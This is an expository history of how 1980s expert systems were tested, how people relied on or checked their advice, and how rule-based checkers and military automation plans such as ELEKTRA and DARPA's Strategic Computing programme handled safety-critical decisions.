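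The fourth requirement is harder to check than the others, because deciding which organisms are likely is part of the problem the program is meant to solve. Even minimum competence in medicine can require expert judgement. The first and fourth requirements also conflict if the only effective drug is one the patient is allergic to. The program then needs a further rule, perhaps to make no recommendation and call a specialist at once.

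Rushby thought that small tests such as those of MYCIN and R1 were designed to show that a system could perform like an expert, not to find out how often it performed badly. Somebody looking only for bad answers can check many more cases, because noticing an implausible prescription takes less time than grading a fairly good one. He suggested several ways of finding cases worth an expert's attention.

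One way to test a system was to change the input slightly and see how much the output changed. If the system recommends a very different dose for a patient who weighs 71 kilograms than for one who weighs 70, somebody should find out why. The test takes little extra work because it reuses existing cases. It assumes that similar cases should have similar answers, but Rushby warned that this is sometimes false, since similar symptoms can come from very different diseases.

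Another way to test a system was to vary the order in which the inference engine applied the rules. He wanted engines to have a test mode that followed every successful line of reasoning instead of stopping at the first. If a case then produced two different answers, somebody would have to decide whether both were acceptable. The shells on the market had no such mode, but some let a tester rerun each case with a different strategy for choosing rules.

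Rushby suggested comparing expert systems with simple formulas. Psychologists had found that adding up a few weighted facts could predict outcomes better than expert judges did. In a study of students' grades at the University of Oregon, the judges' predictions had an average validity of 0.37. A formula that gave all the facts equal weight reached 0.60, and one fitted to the actual grades reached 0.69. An expert system that could not clearly beat such a formula was hardly worth its cost. A tester could also run thousands of cases through both and send the experts mainly the cases where the two disagreed. The experts would still need to see a sample of the rest, because this method would miss any mistake that the formula and the expert system shared.

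### How developers tested in practice

Rushby quoted two other engineers, Green and Keyes, on why so little verification and validation was done. Customers did not ask for it because nobody knew how to do it, nobody learned how because nobody had tried, and nobody tried because no customer asked.

Around 1990, staff at IBM and NASA surveyed developers of expert systems to find out how they verified and validated their systems in practice. According to *Expert system verification and validation survey, delivery 4* (1990), the purpose was to ensure that adequate methods would be available for the space station. Kelley, Hamilton and Culbert summarised the results in *Knowledge-Based System V&V in the Space Station Freedom Program*. Seventy people from about 60 projects replied, and 93 per cent of them were developers. Seventy per cent of the systems were in operation. Most of the systems were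 for diagnosis, and nearly three-quarters of the work was in aerospace.

Fifty-two per cent of the systems had no documented requirements. Many developers associated written requirements with a formal document that somebody had to approve before work could start, and some thought such methods would be disastrous for expert systems. Others built a prototype and, once everyone was happy with it, wrote down what it should do and tested it against that description. This can catch later mistakes, but an unnoticed error in the prototype might become a requirement.

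The most common form of testing, used by 66 per cent, was to run cases and see whether the system did what it should. In 59 per cent of responses, an expert also checked the knowledge base. Forty-four per cent reported structural testing, which is meant to exercise every part of a program. Interviews showed, however, that many of these had only tried to write cases that would cover the rules, or the important ones, and had not measured whether they did. They generally tested each rule as if it were independent of the others. Such tests could easily miss a new rule that changed the effect of an old one, as in the pump adviser and XCON.

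Developers spent an average of 24 per cent of their effort on verification and validation, so they were not simply neglecting it. But for each method in the survey, at least one project had used no other. The most frequent complaints were about the difficulty of telling how much of the system the tests had covered (63 per cent) and of validating the knowledge (60 per cent). Hardly anyone complained about analysing certainty factors, but only seven respondents said their systems had any.

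Respondents had high expectations of accuracy and often found the results disappointing:

| Estimate or expectation | Share of responses |
|---|---|
| Expected the system to be at least as accurate as the expert | 79% |
| Thought it less accurate than expected | 75% |
| Thought it less accurate than the expert | 62% |
| Put its accuracy below 90% | 39% |

Of those who gave an opinion, 96 per cent nevertheless thought their system was at least as reliable as typical conventional software, and 51 per cent thought it was more reliable. These answers do not contradict each other, because a program can run dependably and still give worse advice than an expert. But they suggest that many developers were comfortable with systems they knew to be less accurate than the experts whose knowledge the systems contained.

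These were respondents' own estimates, mostly by the people who had built the systems, and the sample provides little evidence about banks or hospitals. The about five users who replied more often thought the system was less accurate than expected. In *Experiences in Improving the State of the Practice in Verification and Validation*, French, Culbert and Hamilton wrote that they could not tell whether the systems were poor or the expectations unrealistic.

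Some systems also went into use without anyone clearly deciding that they were ready. One respondent called a system "an operational prototype", and another had only a prototype, but it had many users. Kelley and colleagues reported that some teams had taken steps to stop people from relying on prototypes by accident.

French and colleagues tried to improve matters with a four-day course for NASA's developers. When they contacted some of the students several weeks later, the students usually said they had not yet had an opportunity to apply the material. French and colleagues then worked directly with a group of Space Shuttle flight controllers whose program, the Bus Loss Smart System, helped them analyse electrical faults on the orbiter. In most of the group's projects, the same flight controller was the expert, the developer and the user. This avoids misunderstandings between an expert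 and a knowledge engineer, but it also means that nobody else reads the rules.

The group tested the program with simulated missions that used real telemetry, the data the orbiter sends to the ground. They also wrote roughly ten special cases, and inserted rules that made faults occur at set times. They considered testing finished once the program handled these correctly. French and colleagues persuaded them to plan a test with at least one failure on every electrical supply line the program monitored, and to record errors by severity over many hours of operation. When the consultants left, the group had drafted its requirements and design but had not begun the formal tests. The consultants judged their own results "only moderately successful at best".

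Engineers at NASA disagreed about how much of the trouble with testing was specific to expert systems. Culbert, Riley and Savely, of the Johnson Space Center, thought the main obstacle was the way people developed them. They argued that rule-based systems with properly documented requirements could be tested, perhaps more easily than conventional programs. NASA already had panels that reviewed flight procedures, and these could also review rules.

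The survey partly supports their argument, since so many projects had skipped ordinary precautions. But written requirements do not settle which answer is right when experts disagree. Sally Johnson, of NASA's Langley Research Center, was less confident. In *Validation of Highly Reliable, Real-Time Knowledge-Based Systems*, she found no credible way to validate a system on which lives depended, and she thought this included systems that only gave advice. In an emergency, a pilot may have no time to consider how the program reached its conclusion, and might not have needed the program if there were time to check its advice.

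### Logic, soundness and safety

Johnson wanted developers to write down what a system must do and must never do, and to rank each statement by how much harm a failure would cause. Testing could then measure how well the system performed, but the most critical statements needed mathematical proof. Showing that crashes are rare would take thousands of test cases, and no realistic number could cover every possible situation.

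Formal logic was attractive as a basis for expert systems partly because it can offer guarantees that testing cannot. A method of inference is sound if it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. If a program's rules are statements in logic and its inference engine is sound, its conclusions will be true whenever the rules and the facts of the case are true. Builders can also try to prove things about the rules as a whole. For a system that recommends antibiotics, they might prove that it will never recommend penicillin for a patient whose record lists a penicillin allergy. A successful proof covers every possible record, including combinations of diseases that nobody has thought to test.

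Rushby warned that designers had compromised the logic in many inference engines to make them faster. For example, interpreters for Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, left out a step called the occurs check, which prevents a program from defining something in terms of itself. If a Prolog program contains the true statement that every number is less than the number that follows it, and is asked whether any number is less than itself, it can answer yes. Without the check, it treats the unknown number as its own successor. Most programs never run into this problem, but somebody who relies on a proof about the rules needs to know that the engine follows the logic in which the proof was written.

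Johnson listed formal proof of safety properties among Langley's research projects, few of which had got beyond feasibility studies. Formal proof was also easier to apply to definite rules than to certainty factors. A diagnosis with a certainty factor of 0.6 may be reasonable and still be wrong, so proving that the program calculated the 0.6 correctly does not prove that the patient has the disease.

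John Fox, a British researcher on medical expert systems, wrote an editorial about their safety in 1990 and took the argument further in 1993. He agreed that logic programming, combined with good software engineering, was a powerful way to make programs sound. But he argued that soundness was not enough for people to trust a medical system, and that its builders also had to show, as far as possible, that it was safe. He wanted them to look for general design methods that reduced hazards, drawing on both existing safety engineering and AI.

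The antibiotic adviser could reason soundly and still be unsafe. Suppose a patient is allergic to penicillin but nobody has recorded the allergy, and the adviser recommends penicillin. Its rules are true, its reasoning is sound and the proof about recorded allergies still holds, yet the drug may kill the patient. A builder who starts from the possible harm would ask how an allergic patient could be given penicillin, and would soon think of an incomplete record. The program could then withhold the recommendation until somebody had answered a question about allergies. That delay would be dangerous if the patient were unconscious and needed treatment within the hour, so the builder also has to decide what the program should do when nobody can answer.

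## How people used and misused the advice

People who deployed advisory systems relied on users to check the advice. A doctor who read a recommendation for penicillin, for example, could still ask the patient about allergies before signing the prescription. A program that was usually right would be good enough if the user caught its mistakes. But the MYCIN evaluation and similar tests scored only the program's answers, so they could not show how often users would catch the wrong ones.

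In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods, who worked at Westinghouse's research centre in Pittsburgh, examined this arrangement by describing a hypothetical computer consultant. The user starts a session, the program selects the data it needs, the user supplies them, and the program offers a solution that the user accepts or overrides. Designers of such a system concentrate on getting the answers right and leave the user to collect data and filter out bad answers. Woods let readers judge how typical his consultant was, though he wrote that developers had built real systems this way. His article explains how the arrangement could fail but gives no figures for how often it did.

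### What it takes to catch a mistake

Suppose the pump adviser reports a worn bearing with a confidence of 0.8, and the bearing is fine. The technician must know enough about pumps to doubt the advice. But the factory bought the adviser so that technicians could manage without the senior fitter, and the people who needed the advice most were often the least able to judge it. Woods asked how much expertise users needed to recognise a wrong answer or a case beyond the program's competence, and found that researchers knew very little about this. Perhaps users could go by superficial signs, such as an answer that looked strange for that type of problem. They might also remember when the program usually went wrong, but only if they had used it for some time and had learned how earlier cases turned out.

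Users could misread the program's certainty values. Woods pointed out that these values usually only ranked the possible answers, but the screen displayed them as if they also measured how far apart the answers were. A technician who sees 0.8 for the bearing and 0.4 for the filter may conclude that the bearing is twice as likely to be at fault. The ranking also leaves out the consequences of each fault. A sensible technician might check the less likely fault first if it could wreck the motor.

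Doctors in particular had little time to check a program's advice. Szolovits and Pauker observed that doctors often act on an urgent possibility before considering all the information they have. They also complained that doctors had to type in a patient's details by hand, often in a different format for each program. They wanted the advice to appear when a doctor was choosing a treatment, without interrupting the doctor's work. This would make the advice much easier to use, but it would also give doctors a ready answer just as they were about to write the order, when they might have little time to check it.

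A user can check a program's answer carefully by solving the problem independently and comparing the results, but this takes about as long as working without the program. Completing a half-finished answer can take even longer. Woods quoted an account of a program for designing integrated circuits that might leave five wires unconnected. The engineer who had to finish the job did not know why the program had put everything else where it had, and had to think through the whole problem again.

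The user's advantage over the program was evidence that the program lacked. A technician might remember that a colleague had replaced a bearing the day before, which none of the rules covered. An American Express authoriser could hear of a family emergency that the Authorizer's Assistant had no way to consider. Designers could easily lead users to neglect such evidence. Woods quoted a 1983 proposal to let doctors enter facts they considered important, even if the program did not use them, to make the program more acceptable. A doctor who had entered such a fact might reasonably assume that the recommendation took it into account, and stop thinking about it.

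Users also needed the authority to disagree with the program. Formally they always had it, since the person at the terminal made the decision, but Woods doubted that they had it in practice. If the consequences of wrongly overriding the program are too serious for a user, he may never override it, whatever the circumstances. Another user may protect his position by finding reasons to reject everything the program recommends. Woods called this a "responsibility/authority double-bind", in which the user is responsible for the result without really controlling the decision. He contrasted it with referring a problem to a human specialist, who generally takes over both the authority and the responsibility.

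The double bind was more than a guess about expert systems, because researchers had already observed it with decision aids that did not use AI. Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) returned to it in *Behind Human Error*, a review of research on accidents, and argued that an investigation should start with an operator's mistake, not end there. If a technician follows bad advice, for example, saying that he should have noticed does not establish whether he had the knowledge or the time to do so.

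### When a second opinion makes things worse

Woods suggested treating the user as a detector of bad advice with two separate properties: how well the user can tell wrong answers from right ones, and how much evidence the user wants before rejecting an answer. The second depends on how bad it would be to accept a wrong answer or to reject a right one.

An invented example shows why both matter. Suppose the pump adviser diagnoses 1,000 faults and gets 50 wrong. A technician who rejects advice freely turns down 60 per cent of the wrong answers and 10 per cent of the right ones, or 30 wrong answers and 95 right ones. About three-quarters of the rejections are therefore mistaken. The outcome then depends on who makes the new diagnosis. Say the technician is right 60 per cent of the time when working alone, and the senior fitter 95 per cent.

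| What the technician does | Wrong diagnoses in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the advice | 50 |
| Rejects freely, then makes the diagnosis alone | 70 |
| Rejects freely, then calls the fitter | 26 |
| Rejects rarely, then calls the fitter | 41 |

The technician working alone does more harm than good, even though he spots most of the program's mistakes. When he can call the fitter, he cuts the errors by nearly half, but the fitter answers 125 calls and finds that the program was right in 95 of them. If the fitter complains, the technician may start to call only when he is almost certain the program is wrong. In the last row, he rejects 20 per cent of the wrong answers and 1 per cent of the right ones. He can tell them apart about as well as before, but he now accepts most of the program's mistakes.

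Woods cited mathematical models of an automatic monitor followed by a human decision-maker, which led to the same general conclusion. The pair could do much better or much worse than the machine alone, depending on how readily the machine raised an alarm and how busy the person was. A machine biased towards or against certain events was also much less useful to the person, even if it was a sensitive detector by itself.

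Digital's early use of XCON is one of the few cases with figures from practice. About a fifth of the supervisors' problem reports in 1980 were false alarms. That is a respectable record for human checkers, though it leaves out the errors they missed, and they worked in conditions that made checking easier. The first supervisor had done the job himself, reporting faults was part of a supervisor's duties, and a false report took up some of an engineer's time but put nobody in danger.

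### Technicians outside the expected path

In *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) observed technicians with different amounts of experience and training as they used an expert system to find faults in electromechanical equipment. The system's design made the technicians data gatherers, as in Woods's hypothetical consultant.

Passively carrying out the program's instructions turned out not to be enough. Technicians needed substantial knowledge and had to take an active part in the diagnosis to handle situations the program did not cover, fill in details missing from its instructions, and recover when a step went wrong.

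Suppose the pump adviser asks for the inlet pressure when the gauge has stuck at zero and the flow is slightly low for some other reason. A passive user enters "low", and the adviser wrongly reports a blocked filter. A technician who has been forming his own idea of the fault would wonder how a pump with no inlet pressure could still deliver most of its water, and would tap the gauge before answering.

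The study covered one program and one kind of work, so its results cannot be used to estimate an error rate for doctors or bank staff. It is still better evidence than an argument about a hypothetical system. It also weakens the idea that an expert system can make up for its user's lack of skill, since the technicians needed their own skill most when the program had no rule that applied.

Human advisers could cause similar trouble. Woods cited two 1980 studies in which Alty and Coombs looked at people getting advice from other people. In the unsatisfactory sessions, the adviser kept control, asked for specific information, thought about it and announced a solution with little explanation. Consultations with expert systems often went the same way.

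### What users could learn from a rule trace

Builders offered the explanation facility, which listed the rules behind a conclusion, as a way to catch mistakes. This worked when the mistake was visible in the list. For example, a technician who had pressed the wrong key could see the false observation there.

A trace helps much less when the trouble is something the program never considered, such as the pump's loose mounting bolts. It also leaves out why the specialist believed the rules, how old they are and which cases the builders tested them on. The trace therefore looks just as orderly when the answer is wrong.

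J. E. Nicholls, a computer scientist at Oxford, thought this made traces dangerous. In *Book reviews*, he discussed a 1989 report on the benefits and risks of knowledge-based systems and argued that few users could evaluate a chain of reasoning, so showing it to them would only make the system seem more correct. He also thought designers had increased the risk by making the programs seem natural and human, which made their output more plausible than that of ordinary software.

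Nicholls gave this as his opinion and cited no experiment. Researchers could easily test it by giving two groups of users the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations and showing the traces to only one group. If traces help people to judge, the group that sees them should accept fewer of the wrong answers and about as many of the right ones. If Nicholls was right, that group should accept more of both. Woods listed the effect of different types and depths of explanation among the questions that researchers still had to answer.

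Nicholls's claim is more convincing for users who know little about the subject, and so have nothing to compare the rules with, than for specialists. The MYCIN team's specialists argued for years over individual rules and their certainty factors, which they could do because they could read the rules.

Some customers may have received no traces. Woods had heard developers of commercial systems worry that a series of explanations would reveal enough for a competitor to build a similar product. Others saw little reason to provide explanations that taught the user to diagnose faults, since a skilled employee might leave and start a competing business.

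### What doctors wanted from a program

Doctors wanted explanations, whether or not traces improved accuracy. *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* (Teach and Shortliffe, 1981) surveyed 146 physicians. Of these, 85 had registered for a course on medical computing at Stanford in August 1980 and filled in the questionnaire beforehand. The other 61 were those who responded from a random sample of 149 Stanford faculty and affiliated local doctors (41 per cent). Nearly half of the 146 had no experience with computers.

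The physicians rated what a consultation program should be able to do, on a scale from −2 (unimportant) to 2 (important).

| The program should... | Average rating |
|---|---|
| explain its decisions to physicians | 1.42 |
| be available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| never make an error in planning treatment | −0.25 |
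| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

Doctors cared most that the program could explain its advice, and they did not insist that it be perfect. These preferences fit together, since someone who expects occasional mistakes will want to see the reasoning. Doctors also gave a low rating to making the program a standard of practice, which suggests that they meant to keep deciding for themselves.

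Doctors accepted programs that helped with clinical work more readily than programs that automated one of their own tasks. Teach and Shortliffe compared this with doctors' responses to two earlier inventions. Doctors had welcomed the CT scanner, which gave them better information and left them to manage the patient, but had mostly resisted automated systems for taking a patient's history, although these were accurate and reliable. Surgeons were the least willing group, accepting on average 4.35 of the eight applications on the list, compared with 6.03 for doctors in medical fields such as paediatrics.

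The survey only partly supports the idea that doctors feared for their judgement. On average, they thought it slightly unlikely that such programs would lead to "cookbook medicine" and diminish judgement, but their answers varied widely, so many must have disagreed. They more firmly rejected, on average, the suggestion that a program would force them to think like a computer. They also expected specialists to remain as necessary as before.

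Teach and Shortliffe's survey measured doctors' attitudes to programs that most of them had never used. Teach and Shortliffe concluded that doctors would reject a system that gave dogmatic advice, however accurate, but doctors who rated explanation highly might still have been willing to use a program without it. Shortliffe had also built MYCIN, which was well known for its explanation facility. The article is inconsistent about how far the results apply. In a footnote, Teach and Shortliffe warn against generalising with certainty to American doctors as a whole, but in their recommendations they see no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey.

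The course made a small difference. About half of the doctors who attended completed the questionnaire again, and they reported knowing about 25 computing concepts, up from 15. They were no more willing to accept the programs than before, but they demanded more of the programs.

Another survey, *Why doctors don't use computers*, found that practising physicians worried more than medical students and residents about what computers might do to their professional role. Their attitudes also influenced how much they used a hospital information system. The survey concerned computers in general, so it is weak evidence of whether a doctor would accept a particular diagnosis. But it suggests that attitudes of the kind Teach and Shortliffe measured can affect what doctors do.

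### Skill that nobody practises

A user who can catch the program's mistakes today may not be able to in ten years. Woods argued that people learn to diagnose faults by diagnosing them, just as they learn manual skills by practice. If the program makes most of the diagnoses, its users get less practice, but they still need their expertise to recognise its bad diagnoses. The Council for Science and Society, a British body, had made a similar but broader point in 1981, warning that knowledge had only been known to develop well where people regularly used it.

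The best support for the concern that staff would lose their skills came from factories. Studies of automated process control had already raised the problem of operators who have to take over when the automation fails, after long periods with little to do. The comparison with expert systems is reasonable but inexact, because a technician who reads the pump adviser's questions and goes to look at the oil is doing more of the work than an operator who watches a dial. To measure the loss of skill, a company would have had to test its staff before the program arrived, and again some years later without it.

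The doctors Teach and Shortliffe surveyed gave no clear answer on whether a program should greatly reduce what they had to learn and remember. Their average rating was −0.08, close to neutral, and they disagreed widely. Teach and Shortliffe took this to mean that doctors would not recommend learning less when a program was available, but a near-neutral average doesn't support that conclusion.

Beginners may have had more to lose than experts from relying on expert systems. ExperTax, the Coopers & Lybrand system, left difficult tax questions to the specialists, who presumably stayed in practice. But junior accountants start with simple questions. If they learned to run the program but not the tax law behind it, the firm might eventually have had fewer people who could answer the difficult questions.

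A program could also teach its users. The Bank of America used its program for checking letters of credit mainly for training, and a junior employee who reads the reason for every objection may learn faster than one who waits for a busy supervisor. The benefit depended largely on whether the company wanted its staff to learn, and the developers Woods had met sometimes did not want them to.

### The case for relying on the advice

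The alternative to an expert system was often an inexperienced person with nobody to ask. All of these worries rest on the assumption that the user would have done better without the program. In the MYCIN evaluation, however, the judges accepted the program's prescriptions more than twice as often as the medical student's. Had the student been alone on a ward at night, his patients would probably have been safer if he had described them correctly to the program and followed its advice every time, even when he disagreed.

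The evidence from business supports the same conclusion, but less firmly. The Authorizer's Assistant beat American Express's human authorisers in tests, though it is unclear who judged the answers. ExperTax let general staff handle simple tax questions. J. A. G. Hawkins, a reviewer from an industrial technology centre, asked in *Book reviews* whether such systems would shift power in the workplace, as workers began to make decisions they had once referred to a manager. This could benefit workers, but it also removes a second person who might have noticed a mistake.

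Digital and Coopers & Lybrand also benefited from consistency. A mistake in a shared system spreads further than one person's mistake, but it is easier to correct. When one of Digital's supervisors found a faulty rule, an engineer could correct it for every assembly plant in the country, whereas a human editor's bad habit would have lasted until somebody noticed it. This advantage depends on people continuing to report what looks wrong.

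## Hazardous work and decisions without a human check

A technician who doubts an expert system's advice about a pump can usually go and look at the pump. In a cockpit or a reactor control room there may be no time to check, and some of the weapons the US government considered in the 1980s would have had to fire before a person could decide whether they should. Most of the systems that alarmed people were still prototypes or plans. At least one did go into regular use in dangerous work, on Austrian railways, where its rules were meant to stop another program's mistakes.

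### Installed systems, prototypes and plans

| Field | System | Status | Task | Who decided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process plants | Campbell Soup's Cooker Advisor | Developed by 1985–86 | Diagnosing faults in the cookers that sterilise canned food | Plant staff |
| Nuclear control rooms | The alarm adviser that Kingston described | Prototype in 1987 | Finding the cause behind many simultaneous alarms | The operator |
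| Aviation | A wind-shear adviser | In development in 1985–86 | Warning of dangerous winds near an airport | Controllers and pilots |
| Railways | The safety checker in ELEKTRA | In operation from 1989 | Blocking unsafe commands to signals and points | The checker, without waiting for a person |
| Military | Science and Technology Analyst's Assistant | Prototype, delivered by 1986 | Helping analysts to identify Soviet radar signals | The analyst |

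The Computer History Museum's display of 1985–86 printed one of the Cooker Advisor's rules: if the temperature is wrong at a particular cooling spray, the air signals to its controller are correct and the valve is not open, then the valve is at fault. The program diagnosed malfunctions that somebody had already noticed, so a wrong diagnosis mostly meant a longer stoppage. Failing to notice that a cooker was too cool would have been more dangerous, because badly sterilised cans can cause botulism, but the program was not meant to detect such faults.

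Other programs tracked a process continuously. Around 1990, builders of these "real-time" expert systems counted about 200 installations, some of which monitored and controlled industrial processes. The count does not show how many could change a valve setting without an operator's approval.

Nuclear power was further behind. Working groups at the International Atomic Energy Agency were still estimating what expert systems might contribute to safety, comparing applications and recommending which to develop first. They also considered how expert systems could use probabilistic safety studies, which estimate how likely different chains of failures are to cause an accident.

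A firm called Federal Aviation Consulting Services developed the wind-shear adviser with help from NASA. Wind shear is a sudden change in the wind that can force an aircraft into the ground during take-off or landing. The program combined an airport's weather history with flight data and hourly weather reports, and rated the danger as low, moderate or high. Hourly reports could identify a risky afternoon but would probably miss an individual downburst, which may last only minutes. The developers intended the program as a backup for the controller.

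NASA's NAVEX monitored the navigation console that ground controllers used during the space shuttle's return to Earth. Three operators normally followed over 100 radar measurements and up to 50 status lights. According to the museum's display, one person using NAVEX could do the job faster and more accurately, but the display gave no figures from a mission. Even if the claim was right, there would be one person to notice a mistake instead of three. One of the program's rules excluded any radar station with a known bias, but allowed for the case where there was no other station to use.

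Before anything like this could fly, it had to satisfy the people responsible for the aircraft. Duke (1988), in *Application of Flight Systems Methodologies to the Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, explained how NASA's Dryden Flight Research Facility in California sorted flight systems into three levels:

- Level A: a failure could kill or injure people, endanger the public or cost a great deal of money.
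- Level B: a failure could ruin the mission.
- Level C: a failure could give inaccurate results or waste resources.

Engineers might test a level C system with simulations on an ordinary computer. A level A system generally needed a simulation that included the actual flight hardware, or a replica of the aircraft's systems on the ground. Duke held that a knowledge-based system had to go through the same qualification as any other system at its level. Teams could fly a system with known faults, but they had to list these as "accepted risks" and show them to independent reviewers.

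The levels are harder to apply to a program that only advises. If the pilot can safely ignore bad advice, the program belongs at level C. But Sally Johnson, at another NASA centre, had argued that a pilot in an emergency may have no time to question the advice, in which case the same program belongs at level A. Engineers therefore had to predict what the pilot would do before they knew how much testing the program needed. Duke noted that Dryden's staff often chose level B because that took less work than defending level C.

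Military work had the most money and many prototypes. Marsh's *Guide to Defense & Aerospace Expert Systems* (1986) collected reports from a trade newsletter. The newsletter's publisher had an incentive to make the market sound active, but Marsh wrote that most of the systems existed only as prototypes. In late 1985 an Army general said of the technology, "It hasn't done anything for us yet."

The analyst's assistant in the table helped junior staff decide whether a signal came from a known radar and, if not, how it differed. Its builder, Advanced Decision Systems of California, also had a prototype that managed a fighter's defences against radar and missiles, but it ran only in a simulator. Michael Crone and David Hall, researchers from defence contractors, told a symposium that expert systems could not yet direct battles in real time. Intelligence agencies had got further. The National Security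 Agency was already distributing an analysis system to its staff, who presumably had more time to reach an answer than a pilot did.

### ELEKTRA's safety bag

A railway interlocking is equipment that stops a signaller from sending two trains onto the same piece of track. When the signaller asks for a route through a station, the interlocking has to move the points (the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another), lock them and confirm that the route is clear before showing a green signal. According to Kantz and Koza (1995), Alcatel Austria began developing an electronic interlocking named ELEKTRA in 1985, the first one went into operation in 1989, and about 15 were in operation by 1995.

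ELEKTRA had two channels. In one, a conventional program worked out how to carry out the signaller's request. In the other, a rule-based program known as the "safety bag" checked the resulting commands, and a command took effect only if both channels agreed. Nejdl, Neuhold and Theuretzbacher (1987), in *Using Artificial Intelligence Technology in Failsafe Realtime Systems*, described a prototype of the checker with about 100 to 200 safety conditions written as rules. They might have looked something like this (these two are invented):

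- IF the command is to show a green signal AND a train is on any part of the route, THEN reject the command.
- IF the command is to move a set of points AND a train is standing on them, THEN reject the command.

These two rules are not enough to run a station, because they do not cover finding a route, choosing which train should go first or putting the commands in order. A checker needs only a description of what is unsafe, which is usually much smaller than the body of knowledge needed to do the job. Railways had written such descriptions down long before they had computers. This is close to what Rushby called minimum competence.

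Adding rules is also less risky in a checker than in the pump adviser. If every rule in a checker can only reject commands, and no rule uses another's result, a new rule can never let through a command that the old rules blocked. A mistake in the new rule may delay trains by blocking safe commands, but it does not remove the existing protection.

If the conventional program issues an unsafe command once in 100,000 requests and the checker misses one unsafe command in 100, an unsafe command gets through once in 10 million requests, provided the two kinds of failure are independent. Without the checker, a program would have to be 100 times as reliable as the conventional one to do as well.

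The weak point in that calculation is the assumption that the two channels fail independently. ELEKTRA's builders tried to make them independent through design diversity, which means building the channels differently so that they are unlikely to contain the same mistake. But if both teams work from a track plan that shows a section ending in the wrong place, both channels may accept the same unsafe command. Kantz and Koza also reported that ELEKTRA used triplicated computers, so that one could break down and rejoin without stopping the railway. This protects against broken hardware, but not against a wrong rule that all three computers share.

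The safety bag also had to run fast enough to keep up with the trains. In *The Challenge of Real-time Process Control*, Barachini and Theuretzbacher (1988) reported that expert systems had so far been little used in time-critical work, and wrote that their own rule language, PAMELA, "was born out of frustration" with the tools on the market. Alcatel Austria was using PAMELA to build a program of several hundred rules for monitoring railway stations, and PAMELA became the safety bag's language.

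An ordinary inference engine finishes one rule's actions before checking the data again, so it reacts late if a train enters a section during a long action. PAMELA had special rules, called demons, that could run as soon as their conditions were met, even if they had to interrupt another rule.

Interruptions created a new hazard, because a demon could change or delete a fact that the interrupted rule was still using. The language included commands for detecting this, but programmers had to remember to use them. Some of PAMELA's shortcuts also slowed the program down on certain data. In one of Barachini and Theuretzbacher's examples, letting two rules share part of their tests made the program faster if 10 per cent of the combinations passed, but slower if 50 per cent did. In their benchmarks, PAMELA was usually faster than a rival language, but a program that is fast on average can still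 miss a deadline.

If the safety bag wrongly rejects a command, the railway remains safe because the signal stays red and a train waits. An aircraft in flight cannot wait, and neither can a patient who needs an antibiotic within the hour. A checker that wrongly stopped a missile defence from firing would let the missile through. ELEKTRA's years of operation are therefore good evidence that companies could use rules in dangerous work, but mainly where doing nothing is safe.

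ELEKTRA used its rule-based part as a safeguard, whereas many safety engineers would have treated that part as the thing to guard against. In *Challenges for Designing Intelligent Systems for Safety Critical Applications*, Harper passed on advice from an online discussion among such engineers in 2000. A builder should first try to remove any artificial intelligence from the design. If the customer refused, the builder should surround it with conventional safeguards, and if that was impossible, withdraw from the project. However, these engineers were partly worried about systems that change themselves as they learn, and a fixed list of rules that can only forbid actions is much easier to review.

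### The Strategic Computing programme

In October 1983 the US Defense Department's research agency published a plan for military computing that put much more faith in machines. DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983) estimated the cost at about $600 million over the first five years and proposed three systems to begin with:

- For the Army, a vehicle that would find its own way across country.
- For the Air Force, a "pilot's associate" to help with the flood of information in the cockpit.
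- For the Navy, a battle management system that would forecast events, suggest courses of action and explain its reasons.

The pilot's associate and the battle management system were meant to give advice. But the plan also described future "completely autonomous land, sea, and air vehicles" for reconnaissance and attack. For defence against nuclear missiles, DARPA thought people would probably have to rely almost completely on automated systems, because there would be so little time to react.

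Most of the early money was for research. Military applications received $48 million of the $295 million budget for 1984 to 1986. But according to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management*, DARPA set many of its research targets, such as recognising 500 spoken words in a noisy place, with those applications in mind.

DARPA argued for the programme with a story from a recent conflict. A computer-controlled radar was supposed to track aircraft automatically. The enemy, who owned the same radar, sent aircraft in groups of four that split up in four directions as they came over the horizon. The radar jittered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Programmers at home took several days to write a correction and fly it out to the radar sites. DARPA wanted computers that could adapt to such a surprise in the field.

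The example shows why a commander might want adaptable software. It is a weaker argument for expert systems, one of the main technologies in the plan, because a rule-based radar would also have lost the aircraft unless somebody had thought of the manoeuvre and written a rule for it. In a newsletter that Marsh quoted, Mike McCown of an Air Force research centre made the same complaint about expert systems in general.

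The best-known criticism came from Severo Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman of Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility, a group based in Palo Alto. They published it in a computing journal in February 1985, and the magazine Computers and People (1985) reprinted it. They objected to the reasoning behind the plan, though not to military research as such, and they did not doubt that AI was important. They restated the plan's reasoning in plain English as follows. Faster battles force armies to rely on computers, but present computers cannot handle the uncertainty of war, so armies have to fall back on people. People cannot cope without computers either, so the country needs much better computers.

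Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought it possible that in some circumstances neither people nor machines could decide reliably. Weapons had become more powerful and faster, and the people who planned their use were further from the events, so a mistake could spread before anyone could correct it. New technology had helped create this situation, and the three writers did not expect more technology to end it.

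They also argued that expert systems lacked common sense, which builders could not write down in advance. Someone who gives a friend directions to their house does not explain what to do about a fallen tree or a flat tyre, because the friend will manage. Nobody can list everything the friend might need to know. Without this background knowledge, expert systems were liable to react strangely to unexpected events, and DARPA itself had said that war was becoming less predictable.

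DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, was more hopeful. In April 1984 he and other officials told senators that a space-based laser might have to fire at Soviet missiles so soon after launch that a computer would have to make the decision. Senator Joseph Biden asked what would happen if the president made a mistake. "We might have the technology so he couldn't make a mistake," Cooper replied. Biden told Cooper he did not want him running the programme. The exchange shows that at least one senior official thought of computers as a remedy for bad human judgement, though Cooper was answering a question in a hearing rather than giving a considered defence.

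Developers put the case for automation more carefully. Andrew Cromarty of Advanced Decision Systems thought full automation would be necessary where no human expertise existed, communications with people were unreliable, or there was too much information to sort through. He expected that people would keep the critical strategic decisions for themselves and that progress would be slow enough for public policy to adjust. His last two conditions describe real problems for a commander, but the first is an odd argument for expert systems, which need an expert to supply the rules.

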